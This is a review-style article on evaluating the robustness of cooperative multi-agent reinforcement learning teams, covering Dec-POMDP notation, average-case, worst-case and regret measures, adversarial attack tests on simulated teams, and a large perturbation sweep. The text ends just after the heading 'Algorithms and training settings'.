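# Evaluating the robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning teams beyond attack tests

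## Cooperative learning teams and the ways they can be disturbed

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once in a shared environment. In cooperative MARL, all agents receive the same reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Researchers have tried the method on traffic signals, voltage control in power grids, drone swarms and warehouse robots.

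A team usually learns in a simulator and later meets conditions that differ from it in unplanned ways. For example, sensors drift, a motor loses power, or a person leaves a trolley in the aisle. Robustness is how much of its performance the team keeps while such a disturbance lasts (recovery afterwards is a separate property, resilience). Researchers usually test robustness with an attack, in which they search for disturbances that lower the team's reward and record how far the reward falls. What they can conclude from the test depends on how they define the team and the disturbances, and on how they measure the damage.

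### One reward, several partial views

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) introduced the Multi-Robot Warehouse, a benchmark that has all the elements of the problem. Robots on a grid must find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and take them back. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and can drive forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf. Robots are rewarded only for completed deliveries, so a robot may have to make many correct moves before it gets any sign that they were correct.

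Researchers formalise such problems as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In the notation of Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lightly simplified, it consists of

$$\langle \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, P, R, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle .$$

The team is a set $\mathcal{I}$ of $n$ agents, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible world states. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$ from its own set $\mathcal{A}_i$, and together these form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under that joint action, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the single reward that the whole team receives. Each agent $i$ gets an observation $o_i$ from the set $\mathcal{O}_i$, with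 probabilities given by the function $O$, but does not see $s$ itself. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Because a single observation may say little about the state, an agent does better to remember its history $h_i$ of past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is the product of these separate policies, $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$: once training is over, each agent decides from what it has seen itself. If $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, the team return is the expected discounted reward that the joint policy collects over an episode of $T$ steps,

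$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\big].$$

Finding the policy with the highest $J$ is very hard. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP, Amato notes, it grows essentially doubly exponentially in the worst case. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes further difficulties that arise in learning. Each agent's environment keeps changing because its teammates are learning too, and a shared reward does not show whose action earned it. A trained team is therefore an approximation, and its distance from the optimum is usually unknown.

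Most methods ease the learning by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use everything, including the true state and all the agents' observations, and afterwards each agent acts on its local history alone. Three such algorithms turn up again and again in robustness experiments:

- QMIX learns a value estimate for each agent and combines them through a network that can only rise when an individual estimate rises, so that each agent's own best action is also its part of the best joint action.
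- MADDPG trains a policy with continuous actions for each agent, under the guidance of a critic (a learned estimate of future reward) that takes in all the agents' observations and actions.
- MAPPO also relies on a centralised critic, and it limits how far any one update can move an agent's policy.

### Where a disturbance can enter

A perturbation is any departure from the conditions of training, and it can affect nearly every part of the model. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, places disruptions at several points in the loop between agent and environment. In an observation perturbation, the true state remains $s_t$, but the agent receives $\tilde{s}_t$ and acts on that instead. Sensor noise and time delays are common causes. In an action perturbation, the agent chooses $a_t$ but a faulty mechanism executes $\tilde{a}_t$. An environment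 perturbation changes $P$ or $R$. The change may be in the robot's own body, such as a torso that measures 0.5 instead of the 0.3 used in training, or in its surroundings, such as wind, friction or a person who intervenes. The benchmark also allows for corruption of the reward signal, but this matters mainly while agents are still learning, because a team with fixed policies doesn't use the reward to choose its actions.

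When agents communicate, a perturbation can also enter through a message. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes how an attacker takes over one agent and uses it to send a false message. The receiving agent processes this message together with the honest ones from other agents, and its estimates of each action's value shift. If the shift is large enough to change which action ranks highest, the receiver chooses the wrong action, even though its own sensors and motors work perfectly.

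The remaining way in is through a teammate, when some other policy takes the place of the one the team trained with. The newcomer may be faulty, inattentive, self-interested or malicious, or merely unfamiliar. Work on unfamiliar partners goes by the name of ad hoc teamwork, and Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the mathematics. They hold the teammates' policies fixed and average their actions out of the transition function:

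$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^b} P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}^f, \mathbf{a}^b) \prod_j \pi^b_j(a^b_j \mid h_j).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^f$ are the actions of the agents under test and $\mathbf{a}^b$ those of their teammates. The left side describes an ordinary environment whose dynamics include the teammates' behavior. Whether a change counts as a change in a teammate or in the environment is therefore partly a convention.

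The same goes for the border with action noise. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) models a perturbed action by mixing the agent's policy $\pi$ with a disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}$, as $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$. This looks like a glitch at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but at $\epsilon = 1$ the disturbing policy has fully replaced the agent's, and the team has a new member. The labels still matter because a tester who has actuator noise in mind will keep $\epsilon$ small and never test full replacement.

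The number of agents to disturb is a separate choice. Li and colleagues apply observation and action perturbations either to all agents at a small size ($\epsilon = 0.1$) or to one agent at a larger size ($\epsilon = 0.2$). Mild noise on every agent slightly reduces each one's skill, whereas heavy noise on one agent leaves the others intact and tests whether they can compensate for it or are disrupted by it. The disturbance may also be random or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm, and Gu and colleagues apply it at every step, once an episode or at varying intervals.

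Together, these choices make up the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$, which specifies the disturbances that a claim of robustness covers, with their size, their targets and, where the claim needs them, their probabilities. "Robust" has no definite meaning unless $\mathcal{U}$ is stated. Human behavior is not a separate entry point in this scheme. A passer-by who blocks an aisle counts as a change in the environment, an operator's mistyped instruction as a corrupted message, and a person who works alongside the robots as a teammate.

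### Average case, worst case and regret

Suppose a tester has measured the return $J(\pi, u)$ of a team $\pi$ under every perturbation $u$ in $\mathcal{U}$. There are three common ways to condense the results. Li and colleagues define robustness as the average-case return,

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[J(\pi, u)\right],$$

which needs a probability for each perturbation. The worst-case return needs none:

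$$J_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, u).$$

Regret compares the team with the best that anyone could have done in the same situation,

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, u) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', u) - J(\pi, u),$$

and the tester can then report its largest value over $\mathcal{U}$. If the perturbation is a bad teammate, $\pi'$ ranges over the policies of the remaining agents only, since nobody can reprogram the bad one.

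An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Three warehouse robots deliver all 20 parcels ordered in an undisturbed shift. The tester tries four disturbances. In one, a robot stops working, and the other two still leave a share of the shelves to it. In another, a robot parks across the only delivery dock.

| Disturbance (invented figures) | Parcels delivered | Best achievable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
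| Mild sensor noise on all three robots | 18 | not known | at most 2 |
| Strong sensor noise on one robot | 11 | not known | at most 9 |
| One robot idles | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| One robot blocks the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the mean is 9 parcels, a little under half the normal output. This mean matches none of the four shifts, and it changes with the weights. If mild noise made up 90 per cent of disturbed shifts, strong noise 5, idling 4 and blocking 1, the same measurements would average 17.03 parcels, and the team would look almost completely robust.

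The minimum is 0 because of the blocked dock, where any pair of working robots would deliver nothing, so it isn't evidence that this team collapses under pressure. As long as that case stays in the set, the minimum will be 0 for good and useless teams alike. Removing it raises the minimum to 7 and the mean to 12, with no change in the robots.

The idle robot case has a regret of 7, because the two working robots could have delivered 14 parcels but delivered only 7. Better policies could recover the difference. The blocked dock has a regret of 0 because there is nothing the other robots could learn that would help, but the warehouse still ships no parcels and needs a second dock or a tow truck. Measuring regret in the noise rows would require training a team under the same noise to find out how many parcels are achievable. Until someone does, the largest regret in the table could be anywhere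 from 7 to 9.

Villin and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a small but real experiment. They trained policies to play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against nine fixed partners, including pure cooperation, pure defection and tit-for-tat. The game scores each player separately, so it is not a pure team task. Each of three training goals produced the best result on its own measure. The policy trained on a uniform mix of partners had the best average, 8.54. The policy trained for the worst case had the best minimum, 3.00 against 2.00 for the uniform policy, but its largest regret was 9.00. The policy trained to minimise regret had a largest regret of 3.79 and a minimum of 2.26. The worst-case policy had such high regret because its training had concentrated on the partner who always defects, so it mostly defected and had no practice in responding to a partner who cooperates.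 Against 512 random variations on the original partners, however, the worst-case policy also had the best average, so a ranking on one set of partners is weak evidence about the ranking on another.

Villin and colleagues recommend summarizing performance by the worst case when it must never fall below some threshold, as in surgery, and by regret when the aim is to avoid decisions much worse than the best available.

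Regret has two further weaknesses. First, the best achievable return is hard to learn. In their larger experiments, on a cooking game, Villin and colleagues estimated it by training a new policy for each set of partners. If that policy is worse than the true optimum, the regret estimate is too low. Second, zero regret across a whole set of partners may be impossible. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-step example in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if the objects differ. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. No single policy can be right with both, since there is no time to find out who the partner is. Wang and colleagues also consider only competent partners, those with whom the best possible response reaches some set return $K$. Any $K$ above zero would exclude the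 dock-blocking robot from the test. This rule suits their purpose of training agents for partners who act in good faith, but it would not suit a test of sabotage.

All three summaries also share the limits of team return. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) compared trained teams in a task-allocation simulator, where they could count how often several agents picked the same job and all but the nearest stood idle for a step. Teams with nearly identical return sometimes coordinated in substantially different ways, and penalising these clashes changed the agents' behaviour but hardly changed the return. Two teams that each deliver 20 parcels may therefore coordinate quite differently, and the delivery count doesn't show which would cope better with a missing robot.

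### The complaints of the 2023 survey

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023) reviews the work on robustness up to that year and ends the review, in section 4.2.3, with three criticisms.

They objected that researchers perturb states, actions, or policies, but seldom more than one at a time. If a team that withstands sensor noise also tends to withstand a failed motor or a teammate that behaves unexpectedly, one kind of test could replace the others. If not, each result applies only to the disturbance tested, and two disturbances at once could do damage that neither does alone.

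They also complained that the field has too few measures of team robustness, and that testing with attacks is not enough because attacks cover only some of the possible perturbations. The warehouse example suggests a second problem. An attacker who searches the four disturbances for the lowest return will choose the blocked dock, where no team could have done better, and miss the idle robot, where this team wastes half its capacity. We therefore need to ask what other kinds of evidence can cover the cases that attacks miss, and which measure to report.

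Zhou and colleagues wrote that existing studies tend to ignore non-cooperative and malicious behaviour by people. Someone who leaves partway through a job and someone who wants the job to fail may look alike for the first minute, and neither resembles noise optimised against a robot's camera. We cannot tell from an attack result how much such people would reduce a trained team's performance, or whether a scripted or learned substitute can replace them in a test.

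## Attack tests

An attack test starts with a trained team with fixed policies. The tester picks the agents to disturb, called the victims, and a channel to disturb, such as their observations, actions or messages. The tester also sets a budget, which caps the size of the disturbance, the number of victims and sometimes how often the disturbance may occur. A search procedure then looks within this budget for the disturbance that lowers the team's return most, and the tester reports how far the return fell.

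The search is harder for a team than for an image classifier, where any wrong label counts as a success. A victim's wrong action may not hurt its team, because the action was as good as the one it replaced or because a teammate compensated for it. The attacker therefore needs to estimate how much each wrong action harms the team, and the estimates learned during the team's training are poor for this purpose. For example, QMIX learns its combined value estimate on the assumption that every agent picks its best action, so the estimate is unreliable once an agent misbehaves.

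### From one victim to a search for victims

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) published the first attack on a cooperative team in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each learned agent controls one unit and the computer controls the enemy. The team earns a reward of at most 20 per battle, based on the damage it does to the enemy, with bonuses for kills and for winning. A QMIX team with two types of unit, two Stalkers and three Zealots, fought an equal force, and the attack targeted one of the team's Stalkers.

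Lin and colleagues attacked one agent in a team of five. They first kept the four teammates' policies fixed and used reinforcement learning to find which of the victim's actions would most reduce the team's reward. They then altered the victim's observations slightly so that its own policy chose those actions. The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero.

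Lin and colleagues also took over the victim and made it act at random, which cut the reward to 11.1 and the team's win rate to 3.4 per cent. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing one useful fighter out of five. The optimised attack lowered the reward by less than two more points, mainly by making the victim walk away and hide until its team was nearly beaten. Lin and colleagues did not measure how well four good fighters could have done against five enemies, so the regret is unknown and part of the fall in reward may have been unavoidable.

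*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that a team must withstand attacks on every channel, because an attacker can choose any of them. Its framework, MARLSafe, tests states, actions and rewards separately. The state test slightly disturbs observations. The action test replaces one agent with a "traitor" trained to minimise the team's reward. The reward test flips the sign of the largest 10 per cent of rewards during training, and agents trained this way learned to run from the enemy and never won. Because the reward test interferes with learning, only the state and action tests measure how a trained team copes with attacks.

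Guo and colleagues applied these tests to QMIX and MAPPO teams, running 32 battles for each result. On the map that Lin and colleagues had used, MAPPO still won 65.62 per cent of its battles under the state test but none with a traitor. On a map with eleven marines a side, MAPPO again did better than QMIX under the state test, winning 31.25 per cent of its battles while QMIX won none. With a traitor, QMIX won two battles and MAPPO won none, which is too small a difference to rank them.

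The traitor result also gives a rough idea of regret. Ten marines trained with these methods beat eleven computer-controlled marines almost every time. Agents in this game can attack only opponents, so ten loyal marines could in principle ignore a traitor on their team and fight as ten. But they lost nearly every battle, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the traitor's behaviour had misled its teammates. The comparison is not exact, because the ten-marine teams had trained at that size, but it suggests that a better policy could have avoided much of the loss.

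Both studies fixed the victim in advance, although the agent that matters most may change from moment to moment. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) searched for the victims as well as the harmful actions. At each time step, their procedure starts with 400 candidate combinations of victims and actions, repeatedly recombines them, and keeps those with the lowest predicted team return. The predictions come from a value estimate that Zhou and Liu trained separately while the team played with occasional random actions, so that the estimate would cover bad choices too.

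They compared this search with methods that disturbed a randomly chosen victim at each step. The results below are for a QMIX team of three Stalkers and five Zealots. Every method disturbed one victim at a time, with the same limit on the size of the disturbance.

| Disturbance of one agent's observations | Battles won | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 19.52 |
| Random noise | 94% | 19.73 |
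| False observations from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 84% | 19.26 |
| Change that makes the victim's preferred action less likely | 65% | 17.92 |
| Attacker trained to name a harmful action and then induce it | 65% | 18.19 |
| Search for critical agents | 32% | 16.35 |

Each figure comes from about 32 battles, so the apparent benefit of random noise is a difference of one battle. The drop to 32 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. No method was strongest in every test. In a team of eight identical marines, where the choice of victim matters less, the attacker that specifies a harmful action reduced wins to 77 per cent, while the critical-agent search reduced them only to 84 per cent. The critical-agent search also did less damage than that attacker when Zhou and Liu attacked all eight agents of the mixed team.

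### Attackers who know less, and attacks on influence

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can inspect the victim's policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied two much weaker attackers in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The first can read and alter observations but cannot see actions, rewards or policies. The second can add a disturbance but cannot read anything.

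Both attacks exploit cooperating agents' need for a consistent picture of the world. Two agents that must catch a moving target together will fail if each sees it in a different place. The attacker who can read observations learns to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then alters the observations to make the predictions wrong. The attacker who cannot read them adds a different fixed pattern to each agent's observation, choosing patterns that have as little in common as possible.

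Andam and colleagues tested the attacks on 22 tasks in foraging, warehouse work and StarCraft. Observations from as few as 1,000 time steps could be enough to prepare the first attack. On six of the ten foraging tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attacker who had also recorded the agents' actions and trained a copy of their policy. The attacker who could read nothing did little better than random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps. Still, a tester can no longer dismiss a weakness by arguing that only an insider could exploit it.

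Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the attack aims at. Earlier attacks on actions mostly chose those with the lowest estimated value. Against QMIX teams, whose estimates are unreliable for bad actions, this often just made units shuffle back and forth. Lee and colleagues attacked the influence that agents have on one another. They divide the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ and measure how much the actions of one group reveal about what the other sees and does:

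$$I(o^{G_1}_{t+1}, a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t) = I(o^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \tau_t) + I(a^{G_1}_t;\, a^{G_2}_t \mid \tau_t).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent, and $\tau_t$ is the history so far. The first term on the right is large when the actions of $G_2$ change what $G_1$ will see next, and the second is large when the two groups' actions are closely linked. The attacker reduces the first term by blanking out the parts of the observations in which the groups see each other. It reduces the second by sometimes replacing an agent's action with the one least connected to the other group's actions. In a battle, for example, a healer retreats from its wounded teammates.

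Some teams that had trained against another attack and withstood it well lost far more battles under this one. Lee and colleagues also trained teams against the new attack and then disabled one randomly chosen unit, a failure that can happen without an attacker. On the eight-marine map, these teams won 88.4 per cent of their battles, while teams trained the same way but with misleading values in place of blanks won 38.5 per cent. On a map with mixed units, the gap was smaller, at 88.7 against 77.6 per cent. The choice of attack used in training can therefore affect how well a team copes with ordinary breakdowns as well as sabotage.

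### What success and failure prove

Let $\hat{u}$ be the most damaging disturbance that a tester has found in the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}$. Since the worst case is the minimum over the whole set,

$$J_{\min}(\pi) \le J(\pi, \hat{u}).$$

The return under the worst attack found is an upper bound on the true worst case. Suppose a warehouse needs the team to deliver at least 12 parcels a shift whatever happens within $\mathcal{U}$. If the tester finds an attack that leaves 9, the team has failed the requirement, whatever later experiments show. If the strongest attack found leaves 18, the true minimum could still be 18, 11 or 0. To rule out values below 12, the tester needs a certificate that gives a lower bound.

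Running several attacks gives a tighter bound than running one, because the tester can keep the lowest result. In the table above, a tester who tried only random noise would have reported a win rate of 94 per cent, while one who ran every method would have reported 32 per cent.

The inequality holds for the expected return, which testers estimate from a limited number of games. A team that wins none of 32 battles could still have a true win rate of up to about 9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a tester tries many attacks on a few games each and reports the lowest score, that score partly reflects bad luck, so the tester should rerun the chosen attack on new games.

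### Three ways to miss a weakness

A team can survive an attack test and still be fragile because of a search gap, a set gap or an origin gap.

A search gap means that the tester missed a worse disturbance that was available within the budget. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) gives an example from a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars, in which the attacker alters messages to one car at a time. The undisturbed team scored −28.2, with almost no collisions. Two attackers each struck at about half of all time steps, under the same limit on the size of each change. One left the score at −29.4, while the other lowered it to −218.4, with about 18 collisions per episode. Both changed the targeted car's action nearly every time they struck, and a car can only stop or go, so the attackers differed in which car they chose and when.

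A tester with only the weaker attack would have called this team robust. The same problem affects a second result in the paper. Standen and colleagues also attacked a team that communicates through a small learned vocabulary, and its score in the large traffic task fell only from −25.8 to −32.8 at worst. They took this as evidence of robustness, and it may be, but most of the attackers almost never changed the victim's action. These attackers search by following the gradient of the victim's network, which can miss a damaging message even when one exists.

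If one perturbation set contains another, its true worst case must be at least as bad, so a search that finds less damage with a larger budget has missed a stronger attack. The attack that reached −218.4 reached only −177.6 when it struck at three quarters of the time steps, although an attacker allowed to strike that often could have struck less often. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) likewise reports that larger disturbances did not always do more harm. Even damage that grows steadily with the budget may fall short of the true maximum. Attacks also keep improving. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method reduced the reward of a QMIX team with one Stalker as victim further than an earlier method made for cooperative teams.

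In a set gap, the damaging disturbance lies outside the budget or comes through another channel. MAPPO's 65.62 per cent under the state test did not predict its result against the traitor, where it won no battles. A better search through the observations would not have found this weakness, because the state test did not include replacing an agent's policy. Zhou and Liu argue that testers should concentrate on the most damaging perturbations because they cannot cover every one. That is reasonable within a given set, but the tester still has to choose the set. Sweeps across many types of disturbance also confirm that results for one type are a poor guide to another.

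An origin gap arises when a team can fail without being disturbed. For example, two robots that start in a position rarely seen in training may each wait for the other to go first. An attack test uses the undisturbed team's performance as its baseline, so it subtracts such failures instead of looking for them. In Zhou and Liu's experiments, a team trained with a simpler relative of QMIX lost 16 per cent of its battles on one map with no attack applied.

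Standen and colleagues found that, in a navigation game, several attacks on a quarter of the time steps raised the team's score from 1.56 to about 2. They suggest that the team had settled into good but suboptimal behavior, and that the false messages sometimes pushed it out. A tester looking only for a drop in score would count this result as robustness, although it shows that the undisturbed team was underperforming.

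### Harm that the return does not record

Even a thorough search can miss harm if it measures only return. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams trained to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In one task, six agents jointly control a simulated pair of robot hands. The undisturbed MAPPO-based team had a reward of 618.7 and a safety cost of 0.0. When the attack disturbed three agents' observations, the safety cost rose to 21.4 and the reward rose slightly to 626.6. Random noise on the same number of agents left the safety cost at 0.0, so a search that used only random noise would have missed the harm even if it had measured safety cost.

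Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the added safety cost. The limit grows with the square of the number of victims but only in proportion to the size of each disturbance, which would make the number of victims the more important part of the attack budget. The measured growth was slower. One team's cost rose from 7.2 with no victims to 13.2, 18.8 and 26.3 with one, two and three, which is closer to linear than quadratic growth.

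Return can also fail to reflect delays, because a team that finishes late may still collect most of its reward. Andam and colleagues report that their attack made foraging episodes up to 285 per cent longer at the largest budget, though episodes became shorter at some small budgets. Real robots that finished late would use more energy and block the floor for longer.

Return can also make a serious failure look mild. In the table of attacks on the mixed team, the critical-agent search reduced the reward by only 16 per cent, from 19.52 to 16.35, while the share of battles won fell from 90 to 32 per cent. The team still earned reward for damaging the enemy in battles it lost. Testers should therefore report whatever the team's user cares about alongside the training reward.

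### The partner who can always win

Attack tests have a different problem when the disturbance is a teammate, especially one that stands for a person. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, explain it with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a serving point, earning reward only when they serve it. An adversarial cook with no restrictions can stand at the serving point for the whole game, so that the team earns nothing.

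Like the blocked dock in the warehouse example, this partner reduces the minimum to zero for every agent, good or bad. Training against it is also useless, because nothing the agent does affects the reward.

Knott and colleagues argue that an adversary may not resemble real people even if the tester restricts it, for example by forbidding it to block the serving point or requiring it to stay close to a model of how people play. Every restriction is an assumption about human behaviour, and an attacker looking for the worst permitted partner will tend to end up at the edge of what the restriction allows, where the tester usually has the least data on people. An agent could fail the test because of behaviour that no human would show, or pass it and still be unable to cope with a partner who gets distracted.

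The strength of the argument depends on the task. The serving point is a bottleneck that one player can block. Guo and colleagues' traitor had no such bottleneck to exploit, and its teammates could probably have won without its help, so their defeat is informative even though the traitor's choices were unrestricted. A tester can also search for the partner that causes the most regret instead of the lowest return. The cook at the serving point and the blocked dock cause no regret, because no agent could have succeeded in either case, so the search favors partners with whom a better agent would have succeeded. This rules out trivial victories for the adversary but does not make its behavior more human. Knott and colleagues dropped the adversary and wrote specific test situations by hand.

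### The case for attacks

Attack tests are still worth running because they take less time and effort than most other ways of gathering evidence. Zhu and colleagues' method takes about 0.6 seconds per time step, and Andam and colleagues' simpler attack needs neither training nor data. A tester can run several attacks overnight on a team that would take weeks to test with people.

Attack tests also produce failures that a developer can examine. A replay of a successful attack shows the victim hiding behind a hill or the healer leaving the front line, whereas an average score under noise shows only that something is wrong. From the replay, the developer can see which decision went wrong, check whether the simulator made it possible, and add the case to training, as Lee and colleagues did with their own attack.

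Some deployed teams will face real attackers. Andam and colleagues compare their two attackers to known security threats. The attacker who can read observations resembles someone who intercepts and alters data on its way to the agents, and the one who cannot resembles someone who broadcasts false GPS signals. Lin and colleagues chose to attack a single agent because an intruder may get into one machine in a distributed system but not all of them. For teams facing such attackers, the worst case is the right thing to measure, even if it would rarely happen by accident, because the attackers will be looking for it.

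The limit on how much an attacker can change an observation should then depend on the threat. Many of these experiments allow only small changes, a convention inherited from attacks on image classifiers, where the altered picture had to look normal to a person. Small changes make sense if a monitor would notice large ones, or if the tester wants to imitate sensor error. But an unmonitored intruder who can replace a robot's position signal has no reason to shift it by only a few centimetres.

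## Sweeps across many kinds of perturbation

In a sweep, the tester runs trained teams under a list of perturbations fixed in advance. The tester usually puts less effort into finding the worst disturbance of any one type than in an attack test, but covers types that a single attack leaves out. A sweep can therefore narrow the set gap, in which a team passes a test on one channel and fails on another. With enough teams, the tester can also check whether a good score under one perturbation predicts a good score under another.

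Li and colleagues ran a sweep of 82,620 experiments on cooperative teams, which took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors.

### Thirteen ways to disturb a team

The teams worked on 18 tasks in four simulators, with six tasks each for robot hands and quadrotors and three each for traffic and voltage control. Pairs of robot hands stacked blocks and threw objects to each other. Quadrotors flew in formation, sometimes among obstacles. Traffic agents controlled signals on a street grid or drove vehicles in a line. In power networks, between 6 and 38 agents controlled solar inverters to keep the voltage within limits. Li and colleagues call these environments "real-world" because the simulators model real robots or use real data, but they report results only from simulation.

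Li and colleagues trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Starting from a default configuration, they changed one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at a time. They count 34 variants, each trained from five random seeds. They then fixed the policies and evaluated every team in 27 settings: one without disturbance, 13 with a disturbance present, and 13 to measure recovery afterwards. This gives 82,620 experiments (5 seeds × 27 settings × 18 tasks × 34 variants), but most of them re-evaluate the same teams, and the product without the 27 settings is 3,060.

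Twelve of the 13 perturbations come from the six methods in this table.

| | Disturbing observations | Disturbing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gaussian noise | Random actions |
| Greedy | The change that most alters the agent's action probabilities at that step | The action with the lowest estimated value, or the least likely action if there is no estimate |
| Learned | False observations from an attacker trained to do lasting harm | Actions from a policy trained to minimise the team's reward |

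Each method appears twice, at a small size on all agents and at a larger size on a single agent. The thirteenth perturbation changes the environment, for example the size of obstacles, the demand for electricity or the top speed of vehicles.

Li and colleagues score robustness by the average-case return. Written out, it averages the team's discounted reward over starting states $s_0$ and then over the perturbations $u$ in $\mathcal{U}$:

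$$J_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big],$$

where the team collects the rewards while $u$ acts on it. Since this score measures the return itself and not the fall in return, a strong team that loses a lot can still score higher than a weak team that loses little.

The experiments depart from this definition in the environment setting, where Li and colleagues draw 50 random combinations of conditions and report the worst result. One of the 13 scores is therefore a minimum, not an average. Some of the conditions they vary are also parts of the reward, so a team could behave exactly as before and still receive a different score. The quadrotor ranges include the collision penalty, and the robot-hand ranges include the weight on rotating an object correctly.

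The size of one action perturbation is also unclear. The main text gives 0.2 for all disturbances of a single agent, but the appendix describes an agent that follows the learned harmful policy with probability 1, which makes it a traitor.

### How well one score predicts another

Developers usually tune a team for its undisturbed performance. Li and colleagues found that this also makes the team robust to mild perturbations, but that the link weakens as perturbations grow more severe. For each type of perturbation, they calculated the correlation between undisturbed and disturbed performance across teams, then compared it with the share of performance that the perturbation destroyed. The relationship between these two quantities is close to linear (r = 0.85, p < .001). This r value measures how consistently the link weakens with severity, not how strong the link is.

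The strong link under mild perturbations is nearly true by definition, because the robustness score turns into the undisturbed score as a perturbation shrinks to nothing. Part of the weakening under severe perturbations may also be arithmetic, since few differences between teams remain to predict if a perturbation brings nearly every team close to failure. The trend was also weak for action perturbations (r = 0.37, p = 0.19) until Li and colleagues removed the MADDPG teams, which raised r to 0.69. Still, a developer who expects severe disturbances can't rely on undisturbed performance to choose a team.

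Li and colleagues then correlated the 13 scores with one another. Correlations between observation, action and environment perturbations were lower than correlations within each type (analysis of variance, F(2, 153) = 9.53, p < .001). The same test on single-agent and all-agent perturbations found a smaller difference (F(1, 142) = 4.36, p < .05). These results show only that some correlations are lower than others, not that the kinds of perturbation are "uncorrelated", as Li and colleagues describe them.

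The statistics are also weaker than they look. Thirteen settings form 78 distinct pairs, but the numbers in brackets imply 156 correlations in the first test and 144 in the second. Li and colleagues seem to have entered each pair twice, once in each order. Halving the data would lower the first F to about 4.7, which is still significant at the 5 per cent level, and the second to about 2.1, which is not. Even then, the test assumes that the correlations are independent, and those that share a setting are not.

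The comparison between one agent and all agents also changes the size of the disturbance, which is 0.2 on a single agent but 0.1 on every agent. A low correlation could therefore come from either the number of agents disturbed or the size of the disturbance. To separate the two, a tester would have to run both sizes on both groups.

The result for channels is better supported, and it agrees with the StarCraft tests in which MAPPO won most of its battles when observations were disturbed but none when the team included a traitor. A tester who has measured robustness to sensor noise should not report it as robustness to faulty motors.

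Training against one type of perturbation can sometimes help with another. The correlations don't rule this out, because they describe teams that differ mainly in ordinary training settings, and almost none of that variation was meant to produce robustness. For single agents, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods designed for particular disturbances. The method that did best under disturbed observations, which it had trained against, also did best under disturbed actions, which it had not trained against. Another method, trained with randomly varied physics, did best under both changed physics and delayed actions. The paper concludes that the disturbance a method claims to address does not reliably predict where it is strong. Testers therefore have to measure whether robustness carries over.

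### Algorithms and training settings

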